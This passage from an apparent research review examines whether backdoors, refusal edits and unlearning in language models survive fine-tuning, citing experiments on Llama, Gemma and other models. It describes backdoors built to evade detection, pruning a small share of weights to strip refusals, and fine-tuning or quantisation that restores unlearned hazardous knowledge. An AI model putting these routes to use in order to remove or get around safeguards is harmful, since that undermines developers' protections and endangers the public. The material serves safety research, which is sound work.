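- **Training on clean examples of the task that the attacker targeted.** Cui and colleagues treat this as the worst case for the attacker. Clean inputs from that task share most of their content with triggered ones, so the updates reach more of what the backdoor depends on. The user has to guess the task, and BadEdit's results show that even a correct guess may not be enough.
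- **Changing the weights more.** In Cui and colleagues' tests, existing backdoors lost 50–70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of training, and the guarantee in their bound disappears for large updates. Full-parameter fine-tuning is the better choice here, because LoRA leaves the tampered matrices unchanged underneath.
- **Not protecting old abilities too carefully.** Replayed data and frozen layers also preserve the backdoor. The price is that the model may forget things the user wanted to keep.

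The overlap account also suggests inserting random rare strings into the clean examples while keeping the correct answers. Some of these strings might produce activations that resemble the trigger's key, so training would push the value at that key towards the right answer. This could help against rare triggers if the strings cover enough of the space, but it would do little against a trigger made of common words.

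Whichever method users try, it is hard for them to tell whether it worked. Measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger, which users can't produce if they don't know it. Clean test inputs don't help, because a well-made backdoor doesn't affect the model's output on them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the edited models' average scores on general benchmarks stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unedited models' scores. A model can therefore pass every such test before and after the clean-up while the backdoor still works.

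Searching for the trigger is rarely practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. The user would also have to recognise the attacker's target output, which may just be a wrong label.

Testing strings that resemble the trigger may not reveal a backdoor either. Liu and colleagues set their editor to produce a backdoor that ignored such strings. The finished models classified 98.4% of positive reviews as negative when the exact trigger was present, compared with at most 9.4% for clean reviews and reviews containing close variants of the trigger. The editor's first attempts raised the error rate on similar strings by 25–55 points, which a tester who tried many odd strings might notice. Filtering out unusual inputs by perplexity would miss triggers like those in FPEdit, which score as normal text.

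Users can partly check a clean-up procedure by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the model, running the procedure on the copy and testing whether the backdoor still works. If the backdoor survives, the procedure is too weak, but its removal shows only that the procedure works on backdoors of that kind. The same clean training on SST-2 left BadNet at 70% and P-Trojan at 100%, so a test with a backdoor like BadNet's would have underestimated P-Trojan's persistence. Li, Liu and colleagues' survey similarly concludes that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

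Other defences don't depend on removing the backdoor. Yin and colleagues found that two input filters and a safety reminder cut their attack's success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 53.5% to between 10.6% and 14.5%, compared with 1% for the clean model. Liu and colleagues recommend checking where a model came from using signed records and file digests, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. Users can detect tampering without knowing the trigger by comparing a downloaded model's digest with the one its original developer published. This doesn't protect them if the developer planted the backdoor, or if the only published version is a fine-tuned copy from a stranger.

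## Small edits meant to make a model safer

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests in a late stage of training called alignment, which can change weights anywhere in the model. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that users can weaken these refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model. Training on common, harmless datasets made aligned models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than training on harmful examples.

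If refusals depend on a small part of the model, a developer could strengthen that part with an edit before release, and a user could keep it fixed during fine-tuning. Researchers have tried both, but they have tested only the second against later fine-tuning.

### How much safety ordinary training removes

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned all the weights of four chat models on thousands of harmless conversations. On average, the models answered 2.8% of 520 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 28.3% afterwards. The rates after fine-tuning ranged from 10.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat to 44.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

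Newer models have the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The 2026 survey by Li, Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can compromise the alignment of instruction-tuned models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that take spoken input. The success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers rose from single digits to as much as 87% in the worst case, when the models were fine-tuned on harmless recordings selected for their closeness to harmful ones.

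*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken alignment. Alignment may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on few weights. Models may also return towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than alignment. Others concern the fine-tuning data, such as its similarity to the alignment data.

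One experiment by Li and colleagues supports the explanation about first words. They fine-tuned the models on harmless answers that all began with "Sure, the answer is:". After full-parameter fine-tuning, the models answered 61% of harmful requests on average, about twice as many as after training on ordinary harmless answers. The agreeable opening evidently carried over to requests that the models would otherwise have refused.

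### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthen refusals with a method called Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They run 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions through the model and subtract the average activations for the harmless ones from those for the harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a safety direction s. The edit then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

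W + a·s w̄ᵀ

Here a sets the edit's strength and w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input z, the edit adds a(w̄ᵀz)s to the output, where w̄ᵀz is the average of the entries in Wz.

ROSI differs from embedded steering, which amplifies the matrix's existing output along the chosen direction. Suppose s = (1, 0), Wz = (0, 2) and a = 0.5. Embedded steering changes nothing, because the output along s is zero. ROSI adds half of the average entry of Wz along s, giving (0.5, 2), so it can create a push towards refusal where there was none. The formula has no term for whether a request is harmful, and a negative average would push the output away from refusal, so experiments are needed to tell whether the edit helps overall.

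The edit helped in tests on nine aligned models. Six already refused more than 95% of 550 harmful instructions, which left little to gain. Among the other three, the refusal rate rose from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat, from 79.5% to 92.7% in Llama-3.2-1B and from 90.4% to 99.3% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The gains were larger on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. On one collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but the share of harmless instructions that Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with fell from 98.6% to 91.4%.

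ROSI also worked on the Dolphin models, which their developers had fine-tuned to ignore safety. It raised the refusal rate from 50% to 86% in a three-billion-parameter version and from 65.8% to 100% in an eight-billion-parameter one. To find a usable safety direction, Abu Shairah and colleagues had to add a prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests. They removed the prompt for the tests. When they extracted the direction without the prompt, the edit lowered the smaller model's refusal rate to 33.6%. The Dolphin results suggest that fine-tuning can suppress refusals while leaving behind internal structure that an edit can use to restore them.

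However, these models were fine-tuned before the ROSI edit. None of the main experiments fine-tuned a model afterwards, so they give no evidence about whether the added refusals last.

### Steer2Edit

ROSI applies the same formula to every matrix. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, instead decide separately for each attention head and each MLP neuron how much to change it. They compute a steering vector for each layer's attention and MLP modules from the difference between the model's activations in refusals and in helpful answers. If v is this vector scaled to length 1, a component with matrix W receives the change

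ΔW = λ · v(vᵀW) / ‖vᵀW‖

Apart from the scaling, this is the embedded steering edit a·ddᵀW that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned. What is new is the choice of λ. Let μ be the component's average input and g the cosine between v and the average output Wμ. Then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components the edit leaves alone. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component with g = 0.1 gets no edit, one with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, and one with g = 0.3 gets λ = 3.5. A component whose average output opposes refusal gets a negative λ, which weakens its contribution along v.

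In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edit raised the average refusal rate under two jailbreak attacks from 49.9% to 88.2%. Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions fell considerably, from 35.5% to 28.0%. The edit also raised the refusal rate on a set of borderline but safe prompts from 60% to about 66%.

The edit had to be selective, but not limited to one place. When Sun and colleagues spread it over all components, it broke the model, cutting the refusal rate to 0.05% and accuracy to 6%. When they adapted AlphaEdit to change a single MLP layer, the refusal rate stayed at about 50%.

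Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with fine-tuning as another way to change behaviour, but they did not fine-tune the edited models afterwards. As with ROSI, the safety gains have therefore been shown only for the edited model before any further fine-tuning.

### What later training might do to an added refusal

The overlap account gives some reason to expect these edits to be less durable than backdoors, whose triggers rarely occur in ordinary data. ROSI's push depends on the average entry of a matrix's output, so it also acts on harmless requests. Benign fine-tuning data consists of helpful answers, so if the edit makes the model more likely to refuse those requests, training pushes directly against it.

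That pressure should be strongest where the edit causes false refusals. The edited Qwen2.5-0.5B failed to comply with about 8% of harmless instructions, and fine-tuning on a dataset that answers such instructions would work against the edit. The other eight models failed to comply with less than 5%, so the pressure on their edits may be smaller. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies such data in aligned models with no added edit. It pairs helpful answers with harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses, and examines when the increased compliance spreads to harmful requests.

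Glass and colleagues' results don't settle the question because neither of their edits added refusals. A direct test would be to fine-tune a ROSI or Steer2Edit model and its unedited counterpart on the same harmless data, then compare their refusal rates. The edit would have lasting value only if the edited model still refused more often.

### Finding the weights that refusals depend on

A different approach leaves the model's existing refusals as they are and tries to find the weights behind them. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight in two Llama-2 chat models by

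I = |w · ∂L/∂w|

averaged over examples. This estimates how much the loss L would change if the weight w were zero. They calculated one score on refusals of harmful requests and another on answers to ordinary instructions. The safety-critical weights are those that rank high for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

Wei and colleagues set fewer than 3% of the 7B model's weights to zero, choosing those that were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers. The model then answered nearly every harmful request, while its average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they removed the weights most important for refusals without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%.

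The same pattern appeared with directions instead of individual weights. Removing the most important safety direction of the 4,096 in each matrix cut accuracy to 38%. Accuracy stayed at 58% when the edit removed only the part of the top six safety directions that was orthogonal to the 96 directions most important for ordinary answers, and the model then answered 71% of harmful requests. Therefore, some of what refusals depend on can be separated from general ability, but not all of it.

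The studies agree less on where the separable part lies. Wei and colleagues found less overlap between safety and general ability in MLP layers than in attention layers. Sun and colleagues' safety edits mostly changed a few attention heads in later layers and hardly changed the MLPs. Li and colleagues point to a block of middle layers. All three studies include Llama-2-7B-Chat, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

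The studies may be measuring different things. Li and colleagues looked for the layers where a model starts to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, while Sun and colleagues looked for components that write along the refusal direction. Recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. In the audio models, fine-tuning suppressed refusals but left harm detection intact. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to refusals. If so, protecting the weights used to recognise harm would not be enough to preserve refusals.

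### Freezing scattered weights

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety protects refusals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, while freezing different shares of the weights. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the model then failed to refuse.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
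|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing the safety weights helped after fine-tuning on 10 examples but hardly at all after 50 or 100, even with two-thirds of the model's weights frozen. The frozen shares were far larger than the 3% that was enough to destroy refusals. Freezing any large part of a model slows training, which may explain the benefit at 10 examples better than any specific protection of safety. Freezing the same number of random weights would have tested this, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a control.

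The model also lost far more of its refusals in this experiment than in Li and colleagues' study, where it answered only 10.6% of harmful requests after training on thousands of harmless examples. The studies used different data, prompts and training settings, any of which could contribute to the gap. Wei and colleagues also counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so their count could include harmless or useless replies. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of what fine-tuning will do to another model.

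### How a model can get around frozen weights

If removing certain weights stops a model from refusing, the original model needs those weights to refuse. But keeping them fixed during fine-tuning may not be enough to preserve refusals, because the other weights can still change. Suppose a model refuses when the total refusal signal in its residual stream is above zero. The frozen weights contribute 3 and the rest contribute −1, so the total is 2 and the model refuses. If fine-tuning lowers the contribution of the other weights to −4, the total becomes −1 and the model complies, even though the frozen weights still contribute 3.

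Fine-tuning can also shrink the frozen weights' contribution by changing earlier layers, just as an edited fact can disappear while the edited matrix stays fixed.

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism. They did not trace such a pathway, and a simpler change might explain their results. Because every Alpaca example trains the model to answer the request, the unfrozen weights could learn a general tendency to answer that outweighs an intact refusal signal.

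### Freezing whole layers

Li and colleagues had much more success when they froze whole layers instead of scattered weights. To choose the layers, they compared a model's activations at the last token of the prompt for pairs of requests. In the early layers, the activations for a harmless and a harmful request differed no more than those for two harmless requests. A gap appeared in the middle layers and then levelled off. The pretrained versions of three of the models showed no such gap, so alignment probably produces it.

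They set the exact boundaries by multiplying the weights of different ranges of layers by a constant and counting how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests the model refused. They called the range with the greatest effect the "safety layers". In Llama-2-7B-Chat these are layers 6 to 14, more than a quarter of the model, which is much less localised than Wei and colleagues' 3%.

They then fine-tuned on harmless conversations in three ways: training all the weights, freezing the safety layers, or freezing the same proportion of scattered weights chosen by Wei and colleagues' method. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered.

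| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Safety layers frozen | Scattered weights frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 43.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.4% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 12.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 38.5% |

Freezing the safety layers prevented about 86% of the average loss of safety, while freezing scattered weights prevented almost none. The models learned the new task about equally well in all three cases, so the protection doesn't seem to come from learning less. Li and colleagues also report that freezing other blocks of layers did not preserve safety, which suggests that a block's location matters as well as its shape.

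They suspect that many of the scattered weights serve general understanding instead of safety. Another possible reason is that freezing scattered weights leaves the other weights in every layer free to change. When a whole block is frozen, training can't change the computation inside it, only what enters the block and what happens to its output.

The protection weakens when fine-tuning trains the model to give harmful answers. Li and colleagues added 200 harmful examples to 1,000 harmless ones. Even with the safety layers frozen, Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 68% of harmful requests and Phi-3-mini 79%, compared with 94% and 99% when all the weights were trainable. With 50 harmful examples, both stayed at about 8%. Harmless data may damage refusals only as a side effect, which freezing the safety layers can limit, while harmful examples train the remaining layers to override the frozen ones.

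### Who can apply the protection

*RefusalGuard* also reports retaining refusals better than standard LoRA does. Its method preserves the geometry of refusals in the model's activations during fine-tuning, and the model still performs competitively on GSM8K. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this is evidence that learning a new task does not have to remove a model's refusals.

However, both methods work only if the person who fine-tunes the model uses them. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can freeze the right layers itself, but, as Hossain and colleagues point out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce this after release.

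A cooperative user could also repair the model after fine-tuning. The Dolphin results suggest that ROSI can restore many refusals at that stage, using a few dozen pairs of instructions and no further training. Reapplying the edit may be more practical than relying on the original to survive, provided the user tests for false refusals again. A developer who can't count on users' cooperation has to build the protection into the weights before release. Hossain and colleagues' test suite includes one such method, RSN-Tune, which focuses on safety neurons. However, users can still change those neurons, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that refusals can disappear even if those neurons stay unchanged.

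## Unlearning confined to a few layers or parameters

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous viruses still contains the answers, and fine-tuning that weakens its refusals can expose them. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, so that the model can't give those answers even if it stops refusing. Many unlearning methods change only a small part of the model, because developers want to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

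### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Suppose a model knows 100 facts about viruses, and unlearning adds the same disturbance to its activations whenever a text mentions viruses, so that it gets all 100 wrong. If someone retrains it on 50 of the facts, training can quickly lower the loss by cancelling the disturbance, which also brings back the other 50. A model that never knew the facts would learn only the 50 it was shown and any others that follow from them.

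Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that stay intact underneath. The disturbance in this example likewise leaves the underlying abilities intact.

### How RMU works

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is the standard method for unlearning in a few layers. It was published in 2024 with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons.

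RMU starts with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that it trains. It also fixes a layer ℓ and a random direction u. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations h at layer ℓ towards c·u, a large vector that carries no information about the text. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to those of the frozen copy. With averages taken over tokens, the loss is

L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_retain) − h_frozen(x_retain)‖²

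where c sets the size of the disturbance and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. Training changes only a few layers, usually the three that end at ℓ.

This loss requires only that hazardous text produce useless activations at one layer, not that the model lose any particular fact. The layers above ℓ and those below the edited layers keep their original weights. Any knowledge stored there is still in the model, but the disturbed activations prevent the model from using it.

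### How quickly the knowledge returns

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned all its weights on an equal mix of biology and other text. After 50 steps, which included 13 million tokens of biology, the model predicted biology text as well as a model that had never unlearned biology.

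By comparison, models trained from scratch without the biology articles needed 325 steps and 85 million tokens of biology to reach the same level. Models that also lacked the medicine, chemistry and environmental articles needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens. The RMU model therefore relearned biology about seven times as fast as models that had seen little or none of it, so it had probably kept most of the knowledge.

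The original corpus contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). An attacker needed about a tenth of that amount to undo RMU and about two-thirds to teach biology to the filtered models. But the model was tiny by current standards, and the researchers were comparing RMU with their own method.

Training on unrelated text can also undo this kind of unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that trains LoRA modules in several layers to make the model's activations on hazardous text orthogonal to the original ones. They applied it to a 6.9-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model soon answered WMDP's biology questions again. Models trained without the relevant biology did not improve after the same fine-tuning, so the answers can't have come from the articles.

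A possible reason is that the unlearned model has to detect hazardous text before it can disturb the activations. Fine-tuning on any text may make the model worse at detecting it or weaken the disturbance, so the intact layers work as they did before. O'Brien and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because the size of a step varies. Shilov and colleagues used 260,000 tokens of biology per step, while O'Brien and colleagues used at most 32,768 tokens in total per step. Measured in tokens, the 50 steps that undid RMU correspond to about 400 of O'Brien and colleagues' steps. That is consistent with their review of earlier work, in which attackers undid existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

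### Targeting the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that unlearning fails when it targets the wrong components. In their account, when a model recalls an athlete's sport, certain MLP layers look up the name and add information about the sport to the residual stream, and later components turn this information into an answer. Causal tracing identifies components by their effect on the output, so it tends to find the later ones. Changing those can block the answer while leaving the lookup intact.

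Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers by training probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. They chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the chosen components of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false sport, while also training on other facts and general text to preserve the rest of what the models had learned. The components chosen by causal tracing contained the same number of weights, so both methods could change the same amount of each model.

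In the relearning test, each model was retrained on the true sports of half the athletes, using LoRA with a rank of 512, and then tested on the other half. Models whose edits had targeted components chosen by causal tracing recovered the sports of up to 63% of the athletes in the second half, compared with about 20% for models whose edits had targeted the lookup layers.

With only three sports in the data, guessing gives the right answer a third of the time. If the 63% is an accuracy, it would mean the models knew about 45% of the answers and guessed the rest. The 20% is below chance, which suggests these models still gave many of the false answers they had learned. The untrained halves contained only 8 or 32 athletes, so both figures are rough.

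The probe results also support the two-stage account. After edits to components chosen by causal tracing, probes could still recover the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly. They were much less accurate after edits to the lookup layers.

However, the methods differed under relearning on only one of the tasks. In another, Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, and relearning half the players unsurprisingly brought back the rest. On CounterFact's more varied facts, retraining on half recovered almost nothing, regardless of where the edit was made. The evidence for targeting lookup layers therefore comes from a small set of very similar facts, though it suggests that Hase and colleagues' negative result for causal tracing may not apply to every way of locating knowledge.

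### When researchers know where the knowledge is

Researchers normally don't know exactly which weights store a fact, so they can't directly check whether unlearning changed the right ones. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models of one and seven billion parameters on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into six groups. Each group's text could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove some details stored for three groups and preserve those stored for the other three.

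Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set showed more sign of unlearning than one from outside it. Perfect targeting scores 1, and indiscriminate changes score 0.5. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, while SimNPO trains the whole model to give the unwanted answers a low probability. For OracleGrad, a simple gradient method, they specified exactly which weights to change. The table gives their results for email addresses. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that the model got right, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

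| Method | Targeting score, 1B | Still reproduced, 1B | Still reproduced, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 |

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other invented people to see whether the addresses would return. They then asked for each of 100 forgotten addresses up to 200 times. Many addresses leaked after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO and the fewest with OracleGrad. Since OracleGrad uses a very simple training objective, its advantage probably comes from targeting where the addresses were stored in the model.

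The results for AlphaEdit are weak evidence about relearning, because the model still reproduced much of the information before the attack. The comparison between MemFlex and OracleGrad is fairer in the 7B model, where both had removed the addresses equally completely by this measure.

The right weights were scattered at random through the model, so a method that chooses whole layers or matrices could not single them out. A targeting score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that such a method would choose the wrong layers in an ordinary model, where knowledge may be less evenly spread.

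Poor targeting did not always lead to more leaks either. SimNPO was as resistant to the attack as OracleGrad when the forgotten details were phone numbers or driving licence numbers. But it lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25–31 points across the four kinds of detail, so part of its resistance may come from general damage to what the model knows.

### Distance in weight space and rounding

How far unlearning moved the weights may also predict resistance. In *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025), Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues explore using weight-space regularisation to make unlearning tamper-resistant.

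The basic argument is that retraining needs time to cover the same distance back. With the Adam optimiser, a weight typically moves by no more than about the learning rate η in one step, so after T steps

|change in a weight| ≲ Tη

At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 50 steps can move a weight by about 0.001. If unlearning moved it by 0.01, restoring it would take at least 500 steps.

This argument relies on the model having to return to its original weights to recover the knowledge. In Glass and colleagues' experiments, refusals came back even though fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of any edit. Moving the weights far from their original values also does little to prevent recovery if most of the change is in weights that don't hold the knowledge. Distance should therefore predict resistance best when unlearning targets the weights that do hold it and fine-tuning can't easily bypass them.

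Larger changes also tend to damage the model. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) varied the strength of a regularisation term in its unlearning objective. At the weakest setting, 0.0001, the unlearned model was very vulnerable to two attacks. Raising the strength to 0.001 or 0.01 made the attacks less effective, but at 0.01 the model began to lose knowledge it was meant to keep. At 1.0 it even did worse on the retained facts it had trained on.

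If unlearning changes the weights only slightly, rounding could undo it without any training. Users often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A four-bit format has only 16 possible values. If neighbouring values are 0.01 apart and unlearning changed a weight from 0.021 to 0.024, the old and new weights both round to 0.02. If that happens throughout the model, quantisation brings the knowledge back.

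Quantisation is most likely to undo unlearning that makes many tiny weight changes. An edit that moves a few weights by more than the gap between quantised values would largely survive. How much knowledge returns in a real model depends on the method and the number format, so developers need to test the quantised version as well as the one they trained.

### A method that held only nearby

Some methods try to make unlearning hold across a whole region of weights around the released model. SAM-unlearning, published in 2025, minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights θ:

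min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

If this works, a small update δ can't bring the knowledge back. But the training gives no guarantee against updates larger than ρ, and whoever fine-tunes the model decides how large the update is.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested whether SAM-unlearning withstands an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. The method was designed to remove the biology knowledge tested by WMDP, but they adapted it to remove harmful replies from four chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. In all 12 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. At the highest learning rate, the protected Llama-3.1-8B finished within 0.013 of the unprotected version on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

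The experiment shows that the protection can wear off under longer training, at least for harmful replies. It doesn't show how long the original version would keep biology knowledge from returning, because harmful replies depend partly on the model's tendency to answer harmful requests, which may be easy to restore.

### Giving the knowledge its own parameters during pretraining

Shilov and colleagues avoid the search for stored knowledge by deciding before pretraining where it should go. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the knowledge that the developer may want to remove. It then treats three kinds of training text differently:

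- Text labelled as belonging to the unwanted topic passes through the whole model, but training updates only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the normal way.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, the reserved parameters were those of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons.

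Relearning biology then took 350 steps and 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for the model trained without biology or related subjects. This is the strongest evidence so far that deleting a small part of a model can make knowledge about as hard to relearn as if it had never been taught. It also suggests that local unlearning usually fails because ordinary pretraining spreads knowledge across the model, rather than because deletion is too weak.

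The method can also work when some of the data to be removed is unlabelled. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories, then deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved parameters had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated them too. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as model size grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but it is unknown whether this trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

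With SGTM, the Wikipedia model needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same performance on general text. Its slightly weaker general performance may explain some of its resistance to relearning. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained model that was equally good at general text but had never seen the biology articles. In the later stages, the two models relearned biology at a similar rate.

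SGTM also requires developers to choose the unwanted topics before pretraining begins, so it cannot be applied to open-weight models that already exist. For those models, methods like RMU are still among the few options.

### Knowledge the model never learned

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology related to biological weapons, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents. In one version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. In another, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase's training data, and the harmless ones were put back. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model, and the researchers saw no loss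 of general ability.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what filtering had removed from their training data. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to the WMDP questions for up to 10,000 steps, in two runs with full-parameter fine-tuning and two with LoRA. The filtered models resisted this attack far better than models protected by circuit breaking.

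Shilov and colleagues' filtered models caught up after 85–92 million tokens, which seems to conflict with this result, but the attacks differed greatly in size relative to what the filters had removed. Shilov and colleagues gave back about two-thirds of the missing biology. If the documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed were of average length, they contained about 42 billion tokens, and the attack supplied less than 1% of that. But much of the removed text was harmless, so the attack's share of the relevant text may have been much higher.

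Both studies show that filtering delays relearning without making it impossible. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the hardware. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000.

Other researchers have yet to confirm how far this resistance goes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on tamper-resistant safeguards often claim resistance to thousands of steps, while in independent tests the best safeguards resisted several hundred. Those claims mostly concern safeguards added after pretraining, which can hide knowledge that is still in the model. There is more reason to expect filtering to last, but O'Brien and colleagues ran the attacks on their own models and acknowledge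 that stronger attacks may exist.

Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still use what they read. Circuit breaking prevented this, even when the answer was in the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed. Shilov and colleagues expect models made with SGTM to have the same weakness.

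Filtering also works better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it suits precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. In their tests on another team's models, filtering out toxic and harmful text did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning attacks. A model can behave badly without rare facts, so developers can't protect refusals in the same way by leaving out a small set of documents.

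## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

Refusals and unlearning added after pretraining often fail under fine-tuning, so several research groups have tried to train models to keep these safeguards. Most of these methods adjust weights throughout the model rather than making localised edits, but they are meant to provide the durability that some small edits lack.

### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail.

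TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard. To restrict knowledge useful for making weapons, this first safeguard pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. A second phase then repeats four steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the attack worked, using a loss L_TR that is low if the attacked copy still does badly on hazardous text.
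3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would lower this loss, and make that change to the original model.
4. Train the original model on ordinary text as well, keeping its activations there close to their values before this phase.

With θ for the model's weights, the whole objective is

min over θ of λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

E is the average over the simulated attacks, L_retain covers the ordinary text, and the two λ set how much each part counts.

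In the third step, TAR approximates the gradient. The attack changes the copy's weights from θ to θ + δ, where δ depends on θ. Accounting for that dependence would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack, so TAR treats δ as fixed and uses the gradient at the attacked copy as the gradient for the original.

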